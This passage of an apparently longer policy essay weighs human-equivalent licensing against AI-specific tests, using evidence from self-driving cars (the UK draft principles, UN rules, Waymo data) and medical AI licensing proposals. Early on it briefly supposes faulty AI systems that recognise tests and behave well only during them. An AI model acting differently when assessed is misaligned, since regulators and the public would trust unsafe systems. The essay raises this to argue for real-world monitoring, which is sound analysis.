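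Two tests that work in different ways can together miss fewer cases than they would if their errors were independent. Antibodies to the coronavirus can take weeks to appear, and by then a PCR test, which looks for the virus itself, will probably be negative. An antibody test can therefore detect infections that a PCR test misses, and vice versa. A regulator should look for pairs like this by giving both tests to systems with known defects and listing which systems pass both.

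The worst case of 28 also depends on the catch rates staying the same. Suppose 40 of the 80 faulty systems can recognise any test and behave well during it. All 40 pass both assessments. About 7 of the other 40 get through as before, and so do about 10 of the incompetent systems, so about 57 unfit systems reach the public. More tests of the same kind wouldn't catch the 40 that recognise tests, but records of real work might.

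### Two weak tests and too much confidence

Passing two assessments makes a system sound safer than passing one, even if both assessments are poor. Sühr and colleagues warn of "false certification", in which a good score on a human exam leads people to trust a system too much. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. Nobody has shown that those lawyers trusted the AI because of its exam scores, but clients would trust a licence more than a headline about the bar exam.

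Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten AI safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing. After comparing seven methods of making AI safe, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses are shared. They would often fund research on a less reliable safeguard that fails in different circumstances before a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances as the rest.

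Engineers who certify safety-critical software also sometimes combine two kinds of evidence, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification and a long run of tests. Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled this combination in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In a reasonably plausible example, the second line of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third of its earlier level. But if the specification is wrong, whoever judges the test results may well be relying on the same wrong idea of what the software should do. Littlewood and Wright are therefore sceptical of claims that two arguments, each justifying 90% confidence, together justify 99%. The human exam and the AI-specific test can share an error in the same way if both are based on the same description of the job, since a task missing from the description will be missing from both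 tests.

They also found that a second line of evidence can lower confidence even when it is entirely favourable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of systems are fit and the same program grades both assessments, with a 5% chance that it is broken and passes everything. With the pass rates used above, a system that passes the human exam has about an 89% chance of being fit. It then gets a perfect score on a very hard AI-specific test, which only one in 100 fit systems and no unfit ones would do if the grading worked. The most likely explanation is now that the program is broken, which casts doubt on the exam result as well, and the probability that the system is fit falls to about 83%. Littlewood and Wright don't say how often such reversals happen in practice. A regulator can guard against this kind by grading each assessment separately and secretly including a few systems that ought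 to fail.

The objection is therefore a good reason to choose tests that fail differently and to check that they do. But it doesn't justify going back to one test, because in the example either test alone lets through at least three times as many unfit systems as the two together do in the worst case.

### Cost, delay and established companies

Adding the AI-specific test to the human exam keeps out 60 more unfit systems, but also 76 more fit ones. Patients who would have benefited from those 76 systems lose that benefit, and nobody reports the loss as an accident. The tests also take time, and some patients may die waiting.

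Each additional test that a system has to pass increases the number of fit systems wrongly rejected. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes an eight-station exam for surgical trainees, with a different operation at each station. Nine of the 13 trainees passed on their overall mark, but only one passed every station. If AI systems had to pass eight independent tests that each wrongly failed 5% of fit systems, about a third of fit systems would fail at least one.

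Some wrong rejections come from the way testers put the questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models judged how urgently patients needed care. Their average score was 63.6% in an exam-like format and 70.1% when the testers sent messages as a patient might write them, without fixed answer options. Making tests more like the work is one way to reject fewer fit systems without approving more unfit ones. Möltner and colleagues suggest another way for students, setting a high pass mark on the first exam and giving everyone below it a second exam written to separate adequate candidates from inadequate ones. For AI systems, this would suit the test of ordinary competence but not tests for AI-specific faults, since an excellent exam score is poor evidence that a system lacks them.

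A regulator can shorten the delay by running both assessments at once, or by letting a system treat a limited number of patients under supervision while the second assessment continues. Either option costs more, because some systems will go through a test they didn't need.

The cost also falls unevenly. A $2 million assessment is 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $2 billion, and all of it for a start-up that earns $2 million. Established companies may therefore welcome strict rules. Human professionals also have an interest in where the standard is set, since a doctor who helps set it for a medical AI is setting it for a competitor. A regulator can charge small companies less, pay for shared test facilities, and base the human standard on measured performance instead of a professional body's opinion. These measures reduce the advantage of large companies but don't remove it,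 because large companies can afford more staff to prepare for the tests. Large companies have the same advantage in drug approval, yet few people conclude that new drugs should go untested.

### Duplication and contradictory demands

Some of the testing in a parallel regime is redundant. In the example, the AI-specific test catches 24 of the incompetent systems, but the human exam would catch about 22 of those anyway. If the regulator removed the questions about ordinary competence from the AI-specific test, the test would be shorter and only 2 or 3 more unfit systems would get through. Duplication is thus mostly a design fault, and a regulator can find it by checking which failures only one assessment detects.

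Contradictory demands are harder to deal with. Suppose a multiple-choice exam has 100 questions with four options each, a pass mark of 74, and no penalty for wrong answers. A model knows 70 of the answers. If it guesses the other 30, it can expect 77 or 78 marks and will probably pass. If it admits that it doesn't know, it gets 70 and fails. An AI-specific test for overconfidence would reward admitting ignorance over guessing, so a developer who trains the model for one assessment makes it worse at the other.

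Here the two tests conflict but the standards don't, because a competent doctor is also supposed to admit ignorance. The regulator could give partial credit for "I don't know" in the AI's version of the exam, but its score could then no longer be compared with a human candidate's. The standards themselves can also conflict. For example, a duty of confidentiality may forbid a hospital from keeping the detailed logs that an AI-specific rule requires. One authority then has to decide which duty prevails, and it should do so before a company breaks one of them.

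### Testing people and AI together

Both parts of a parallel regime usually test an AI system on its own, although many systems will work with a person. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, showed how much this difference can matter. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and whether to seek care. Some could consult one of three language models, while the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

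On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, less often than people without them. The two groups did about equally well at deciding whether to seek care. In more than half of a sample of 30 conversations, the user's first message left out important information. The models also gave inconsistent advice: when two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

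Both halves of a parallel regime could have missed the problem. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people.

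Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) conclude in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that evaluation should centre on people and AI working together, and they call such tests centaur evaluations. Their proposal rivals all three positions on human standards and AI-specific tests, because those positions mostly concern the AI alone. The project's page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives the result as Y = f(K, L), where Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of computing the AI may use and L is the person's time in minutes. Testers measure f(0, L) for the person alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone and f(K, L) for both. The benefit of giving the person the AI is f(K, L) − f(0, L). Testers can also work out how much one more minute of the person's time would add.

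In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of AI alone push developers towards replacing people and neglect abilities that a colleague needs, such as asking a useful question or showing uncertainty. They would keep these tests as a cheap first screen, and accept that self-driving cars need thorough testing of this kind. Developers would then test with simulated people while improving a system, and with real people before releasing it. Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that testing with people is slow and expensive by saying that researchers can share platforms and recruit participants online. They also hope that simulated people will save money, but agree that simulations can't replace real people, which fits what Bean and colleagues found.

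Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One group of researchers ran experiments on two different tasks. In recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

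The result also depends on how testers set up the experiment. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, teams tended to beat the better of the person or the AI working alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse. None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so something else may explain the difference. The choice of tasks also matters. *CentaurEval* (2025) used programming problems selected so that AI could rarely solve them by itself. Software engineers solved 20% of them alone and 30% with AI, while AI alone solved almost none.

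A team test can't replace the other assessments. It needs a required level like any other test, and a few hundred participants are unlikely to meet a fault that appears once in 10,000 cases. It is also of little use for a system that works without a person. But for a system that advises people, it measures what matters most to them. The obvious minimum is that people with the system should do at least as well as people without it. All three models that Bean and colleagues tested would have failed this minimum on naming conditions.

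The proposal may also have a result its supporters don't want. If an AI does better alone than with a person checking it, as with the hotel reviews, a regulator that cares only about accuracy has a reason to remove the person. Kulveit and colleagues have other reasons for keeping people involved, including jobs and human control over AI, but these raise questions of public policy that a licensing test can't settle.

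### When it is not worth the cost

Sometimes a second assessment costs more than the harm it prevents. Fanshawe and colleagues cite work showing that an additional medical test can even make a diagnosis worse overall. In the example, suppose the AI-specific test costs $100,000 for each system and a fit system is worth $1 million to the public. After the human exam, 844 systems remain, so testing them costs $84.4 million, and wrongly rejecting 76 fit ones costs another $76 million. The test stops 60 unfit systems, so it is worth its cost only if they would have done more than about $2.7 million of harm each. An unfit system that reads cancer scans could easily do that much harm, but one that suggests recipes probably couldn't.

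The human exam can also stop being worth keeping. Leading models now score so well on many professional exams that few would fail. Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 systems were incompetent in the ordinary way, 80 had AI-specific faults and 915 were fit. Adding the human exam to the AI-specific test would then exclude about 5 unfit systems and about 41 fit ones. The regulator could drop the exam and still require human-level performance, measured in other ways.

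Direct evidence can also be cheaper than either assessment when mistakes are easy to notice and undo. A company that uses AI to sort its invoices can check a sample every week and correct the errors. A hospital can't do the same with missed cancers, because it may not learn of them for years.

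## Self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars are the clearest case so far of regulators requiring a machine to match a person. A British Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to equal a particular kind of human driver, and United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 set the same standard. Neither defines that driver in numbers, so officials, manufacturers and researchers have had to work out how to tell whether a car drives that well.

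### The driver Britain chose

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles and to use it in judging whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with the cars than without them. The first draft appeared on June 17, 2026, in the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

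The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier consulted on three options for how safe a self-driving car should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Suppose someone pulls out of a side road and a self-driving car hits them. Under the first option, a regulator asks whether a careful driver would have seen the danger coming and slowed down. Under the second, the regulator asks who was at fault. Under the third, the regulator adds the crash to the year's total and compares that total with what average drivers would have had. Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and the Commissions left the choice to the transport secretary.

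The draft adopts the first option. The average across all drivers includes those who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless, so the careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver. The Act would also have let the government aim for a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, but the draft sets equivalence as the minimum.

### A percentage or a higher standard

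Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as the safest few per cent of drivers. The government declined, mainly because nobody could check such a target before approving a car. Suppose a pilot fleet of 200 cars drives 10 million miles in a year. About 90 people are killed or seriously injured for every billion miles driven in Britain, so average drivers would cause roughly one such casualty in 10 million miles. A fleet no safer than average would have about a 40% chance of causing none that year.

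The comparison figures have problems too. Risk varies between types of road, official statistics don't cover every collision, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. These are good reasons not to make a numerical target a condition for entry, but weaker reasons for having no target once the cars have driven far enough to be compared. The Act already requires a yearly report on how the fleet performs, but the draft adds no target to it.

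The government gives three reasons for rejecting a higher standard. First, nobody has defined one, and people asked to describe a driver of that standard mostly listed behaviours they also expected of a careful and competent driver. Second, it would add to the requirements of the UN rules. Third, it would delay the introduction of the cars and any reduction in deaths they bring. One respondent also feared that very cautious cars would provoke human drivers to drive aggressively.

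The first reason against a higher standard applies equally to the one the government chose, careful and competent driving, since the Department for Transport accepts that its earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of it. The argument that a higher standard would cause delay is stronger, but it depends on how long manufacturers would need to meet that standard, which the consultation paper doesn't estimate. Public demand supports a higher standard, since more people in Suraci's British survey were willing to use a self-driving car if it was slightly safer than a careful and competent driver.

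### A driving test for software

The draft sets standards for behaviour rather than a numerical threshold. It lists ten principles, most of which would make sense to a learner driver. A self-driving car should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. It should also deal safely with emergency services and vulnerable people such as cyclists and children.

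Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have worked together to adapt the driving examiners' assessment framework for software. They will first apply it to companies that want to run commercial pilots, and the government expects it to help with full authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for cars that keep themselves in lane. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This standard is far above the level of a new licence-holder, and officials can find drivers who meet it and observe them.

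If testers only copy the learner's driving test, they also copy the gaps Koopman found in it. But they can also simulate the same junction thousands of times, with a child stepping into the road a tenth of a second earlier each time.

The government identifies two of the principles as specific to machines. Principle 9 says a car should drive itself only within the limits of its design, and should have a plan for when it may exceed them. Human drivers make a similar judgment. Rural drivers in the government's research said that a competent driver decides not to drive when conditions are poor. But a person makes that judgment each time, while a company has to define the limits in advance and make the software detect when the car is about to exceed them. For example, a car approved for dry city streets needs a plan for when it starts to snow halfway through a journey.

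Principle 10 says that the design should take account of where the car will drive. If a company compares its cars with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and circumstances, and must represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A company therefore can't qualify just by showing that its cars outperform drivers in Phoenix as a whole, since that group includes drunk drivers.

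Respondents to the earlier call for evidence named other abilities that only machines have or need, including detecting their own faults and sharing lessons across a fleet. The draft statement omits these, along with cyber security, explanations of the software's decisions and software updates. The government intends to deal with most of them through vehicle approval or the conditions of each authorisation. The statement alone therefore sets a mostly human-equivalent standard, and the scheme has a parallel set of AI-specific tests only when approval and authorisation are included.

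The approach rests on the Department for Transport's stated expectation that, if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. This is plausible for behaviours that directly prevent crashes, such as slowing down near a school. But a car could show every behaviour on the list and still have a fault shared across the fleet, so only crash records from real roads can confirm the expectation.

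### What people thought they were agreeing to

The government also commissioned six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the share of participants who thought "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The share who agreed that the standard could apply to both people and machines rose from about 55% to 89%.

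The workshops had only 84 participants, so they can't show what the country thinks. Some of the people who came to accept the benchmark of careful and competent driving may also have endorsed a higher standard than the one the government will enforce. The organisers showed participants a graph of driving quality that placed the benchmark at the top, well above the average. People accepted it only once they understood that it was higher than average driving. Some took it to mean the best 5% of drivers, while one thought that half of all drivers met it. The researchers recommend criteria that only the very best drivers would meet, which the Act doesn't require.

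Participants found the phrase vague, and several wanted to add to it. One urban driver asked for "exceptionally careful and competent", and a driving instructor with 22 years' experience proposed the standard of an experienced instructor. Some rural non-drivers objected to any comparison with people because they thought a machine should do better, as they would expect of a machine in surgery. An urban non-driver replied, in effect, that nobody bans all human drivers after one accident, so self-driving cars deserve some of the same leniency.

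In the final survey, 35 participants said they would most trust independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world injury and collision data, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They seem to have cared more about who checks the car than about which human driver it has to match.

The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), and the government doesn't appear to have published a response by early December. BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, expects ministers to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. ITS UK, a transport technology association, calls the draft a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical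 requirements for evidence.

### The UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules on June 24, 2026 that require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A manufacturer shows this mainly with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a taxi service in Leicester, the main claim might be that the car is safe enough to carry passengers there in daylight. That claim would rest on narrower ones, such as that the car notices cyclists in heavy rain, each with its own test results. A reviewer can reject the claim about rain and still accept most of the argument.

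The rules also require auditors to examine the company's safety management system, meaning how it finds hazards, decides what to fix and controls changes to the software. This audit partly replaces the years of supervised training that a licensing authority relies on when it judges a doctor. It gives the authority some evidence about untested situations, because a company with good procedures is more likely to have considered them.

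Third, manufacturers must show that their virtual tests, test tracks and road trials are credible. If a simulator gives the tyres more grip than real ones have, a car that stops in time in the simulation could hit someone on the street, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. After approval, manufacturers must monitor and report how the cars perform, and the cars must carry a recorder for safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

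The rules contain few fixed pass marks. UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach can cover failures that aren't on any list, but it depends heavily on the skill of the reviewers and the honesty of the company. According to the Department for Transport's summary of responses to Britain's call for evidence, some of the 80 people and organisations who responded made this complaint about the British plans, which they thought relied too much on manufacturers' own safety cases. They compared the plans unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers and of medicines.

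The rules leave open how to apply the human level. In May 2026 Britain proposed adding to the official guidance that each manufacturer should explain how it worked out what a competent and careful driver would do. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer could model a reference driver or compare behaviours. Two companies could therefore claim to meet the same standard while defining a competent and careful driver differently. This matters more because countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a company could take its safety case to the least demanding authority. Britain has some protection against this because it decides separately whether a car may drive itself on British roads.

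Sources give different dates for when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after the vote. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. The British government also expects it to take effect in early 2027.

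The forum adopted a second text, a global technical regulation, for countries such as the United States that belong to a different agreement. The regulation does not apply directly in any country. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin the process of adopting some or all of it into national law, and a country that decides it can't must notify the forum and explain why.

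### A reference driver made of equations

Regulation 157, an older UN rule for systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on motorways, includes a numerical model of a competent and careful driver. Testers can use the model to decide whether a person could have avoided a crash. The system should avoid any crash that the modelled driver avoids, and a crash that the modelled driver doesn't avoid counts as unpreventable.

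Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead, and the gap to it is closing at 10 metres per second. The model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Its braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there until the two cars reach the same speed.

| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.40 s | 4.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
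| Braking builds up evenly | 0.60 s | 5.54 m |
| Full braking | 1.02 s | 3.92 m |
| Total | 2.77 s | about 21 m |

The third figure is 10 × 0.6 minus the 0.46 m that the early braking saves. By the end of that stage, the closing speed has dropped to 7.72 m/s, so the last stage covers 7.72² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 3.92 m. If the other car cuts in less than about 21 m ahead, the model hits it, and a self-driving car that also hits it has still met the human standard.

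Another setting in the model complicates this calculation. The other car counts as a danger only when the time to collision drops below 2 seconds, which at this closing speed means a gap of 20 m. A driver who started to perceive the risk only then would need 21 m to avoid a crash, and so would hit even a car that had moved in 50 m ahead. A driver who had already perceived the other car would need only 17 m, for the delay and the braking. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, even that driver would crash, because the delay and braking take about 30.4 m and the gap at 2 seconds is 30 m. Few careful drivers would wait that long to react to a slow car in plain view.

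Olleja and colleagues (2025) compared this model and a second one from the same regulation with real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded everyday driving. In each one, another car had cut in and the driver had avoided a crash. They then simulated each model in the driver's place. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and crashed in three cases. The second, which responds gradually as a situation becomes riskier, braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements of the other car.

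The comparison favours the human drivers, because a near-crash is by definition a case in which the driver avoided a crash. If the sample had been 38 real crashes, the models could only have equalled or beaten the humans. But the drivers were ordinary motorists, not people chosen for being careful. A model of a careful driver shouldn't crash where they didn't, especially not by braking late. With so few cases, the first model's crash rate in such situations could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%.

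A regulator that used the late-braking model to approve vehicles would excuse some crashes that ordinary people avoid. One that used the early-braking model would require more of the software than of people, and might push manufacturers towards cars that brake hard for no obvious reason and get hit from behind. Olleja and colleagues conclude that such models need substantial improvement and testing against real near-crashes before regulators rely on them.

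### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, so regulators can look at the company's results as well as models. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the cars' crash rate over their first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers. They calculated Waymo's rate from the crash reports it must file with the American regulator, and the human rate from crash records for the same cities and similar types of vehicle and road.

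Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from the human rate. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less common. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those that caused an injury were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less common (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash in the study was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

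Insurance claims are a partial check on these results, because they depend on who was liable. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which supplied the data, found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. Waymo's cars had two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. With so few claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

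Both results compare Waymo with drivers as they are, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. They therefore apply to the third of the Law Commissions' options, although Britain chose the first. Waymo would probably still be safer if compared only with careful drivers. Suppose impaired and distracted people drive 10% of the miles but have half of the serious crashes. The remaining drivers then have serious crashes at 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the average rate. A fleet at 15% of the average rate would still have about 73% fewer serious crashes per mile than those drivers. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if their rate were less than a sixth of the average, and nobody has measured whether it is.

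Other limits matter more. The crash study left out motorways, and its authors work for Waymo. Deaths are still too rare to compare. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had two or three over the distance Waymo had covered by March 2026. Even a record of no deaths over that distance could be luck, because average drivers would have none about 7% of the time. The Department for Transport notes that results from one operator in the United States may not hold for other companies or for Britain.

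Crash totals can also hide faults. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so those violations don't appear in the crash figures. A lower total can also hide greater harm to one group. Suppose a city's drivers seriously injure 80 people in cars and 20 cyclists a year, and self-driving cars would seriously injure 30 of each. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 60, but injuries to cyclists would rise by 50%. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* objects to judging self-driving cars by such totals alone, and adds legal, regulatory and ethical considerations. Britain's sixth principle, that manufacturers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, addresses part of this objection. Waymo's figures for cyclists and pedestrians suggest that its cars haven't shifted risk onto them.

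### Waymo against an attentive driver

Waymo's researchers have also compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger, which is closer to the careful and competent driver. Unlike the driver in Regulation 157, this one has no fixed reaction time. The model estimates when events would have begun to contradict a driver's expectations, and uses data from real crashes and near-crashes to estimate how soon an attentive person would respond.

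In a 2022 study, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 situations in which one driver had to respond to another's mistake. A model of an attentive human driver avoided 10 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 12 and reduced the risk by 93%.

Waymo's lead over this driver is much smaller than its lead over the average one. Most of the benefit in these crashes would have come from paying attention, which a sober person can also do. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance, and Waymo ran the simulations of its own product. The study also tests only how the software responds to other people's mistakes, not whether it makes its own, such as braking for a shadow.

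A model of an attentive driver is still a better benchmark for British authorisation than the crash record. A regulator can compare a car with the model before the car carries passengers, and can base the test situations on British roads and drivers, in line with Principle 10. Before accepting the results, the regulator would need someone outside the company to check the model against how people actually drive, as Olleja and colleagues did for Regulation 157.

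## Medicine

In the United States, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, and state boards license doctors. An AI system that diagnoses illness and prescribes drugs could be regulated by either, and they require very different evidence.

### Devices and practitioners

The FDA approves a device for a stated use. To sell software that marks suspicious spots on CT scans of adult lungs, a company has to specify the patients, the type of scan and the output, then test the software on scans with a confirmed diagnosis. Approval doesn't cover reading brain scans or recommending surgery. A medical licence would let a doctor do both. The licensing system relies on training, conscience and the threat of discipline to keep a lung specialist from performing brain surgery.

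The device system works well for narrow software. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, count more than 1,000 AI tools that the FDA has cleared, mostly for well-defined tasks. The system works less well for a chatbot that can interpret a lab result, choose a dose and advise on diabetes in one conversation, because its maker can't list everything patients will ask. By April 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI models, which produce text or images (Bressman, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, 2026).

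### Comparing a device with clinicians

Most AI devices reach the American market after the company shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. FDA clearance therefore doesn't always mean a tool has performed as well as doctors.

A company that compares its device with doctors rarely has to prove the device is better. It can run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the device is worse by more than a stated amount, called the margin. Suppose radiologists find 90% of cancers, the device finds 89%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. With 200 cancers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points worse to 5 points better. The device fails because it could be worse by more than the 5-point margin. With the same percentages and 1,000 cancers in each group, the interval would run from 3.7 points worse to 1.7 points better,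 and the device would pass.

The margin by which a device may fall short of clinicians is a policy choice. A margin of 5 points could mean up to five more missed cancers in every 100, which has to be justified by some benefit, such as shorter waits. Losses can also add up if each new device is compared only with the one before it. With a 5-point margin, three approvals in a row could lower detection from 90% to 75%. Comparing every device with clinicians prevents this.

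MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, used a non-inferiority design. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

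The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The margin allowed up to 20% more of them with AI. The researchers reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its margin narrowly, since the upper limit of 1.18 is just below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

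The MASAI trial compared two services that both included radiologists. It is good evidence for dropping the second reader of most mammograms, but it doesn't show that the software can replace the first reader. The trial also had no test designed for AI-specific faults. It counted missed cancers whatever their cause, so a common fault would have raised the total, but a rare one could have gone unnoticed.

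### Licensing software like a clinician

A company could run a trial like MASAI for one task, but it could hardly run one for everything a family doctor does. Two groups of American researchers therefore propose licensing AI systems much as states license clinicians. Bressman and colleagues model their proposal not only on doctors but also on nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under supervision. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published the second proposal in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026.

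In an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman explained how their proposal would work. Suppose a rural clinic has lost its doctors and wants an AI system to provide primary care. The system must first score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It then treats a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians review its cases. If it does well enough, it gets a licence for a limited job in that clinic, which might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence must be renewed every year or two.

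| Step | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | "AI national board examinations" in defined skills | Human licensing exams, at or above the human median |
| Supervised period | Pilot in accredited health systems | Set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases |
| Scope | Named functions and patients, with a stated degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in one setting |
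| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance | Every one or two years, plus monitoring |
| Local vetting | A hospital committee grants privileges and can switch the system off | Each institution checks results on its own patients |
| Regulator | Ideally a federal digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state boards | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department |

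Most of these steps copy human licensing, and the local vetting resembles how hospitals decide which procedures each doctor may perform. The narrow scope is closer to device approval. Most of the AI-specific steps are in the first proposal. According to the table that Penn LDI reproduces from it, a licensing board could order a company to patch its model or add safeguards, and would keep a public database of models it had disciplined.

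The human median is a stricter standard than the exam's pass mark, which represents a barely competent candidate. It would also be awkward to apply. Since 2022, candidates have received only a pass or fail on the first part of the exam, so the exam's owners would have to calculate a median from unpublished scores. The best models already beat human experts on questions of this kind, so most unfit systems would have to be excluded during the supervised period. A residency teaches young doctors as well as testing them, but it would only test a model that doesn't learn from its patients.

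Both proposals need Congress or federal agencies to act before they can take full effect. Bergman wants federal certification to bind the states but leave them power over matters such as supervision and scope of practice. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would instead have each state license the companies that run medical AI. These companies would start with a two-year provisional licence and need insurance, a named official and a medical director. The bill also favours approval by requiring the state board to decide within 90 days of a complete application and letting it restrict what AI may do only by a two-thirds vote.

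The FDA has also moved towards assessing AI the way clinicians are assessed. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI that describes a "competency assessment" inspired by how doctors train. A company would first test its product against benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical use. Under the paper's risk scheme, oversight would increase with the system's autonomy and the harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less able than doctors to notice errors. The FDA's paper asks 26 questions and isn't draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*, so companies don't have to follow it.

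### Exams, expertise and responsibility

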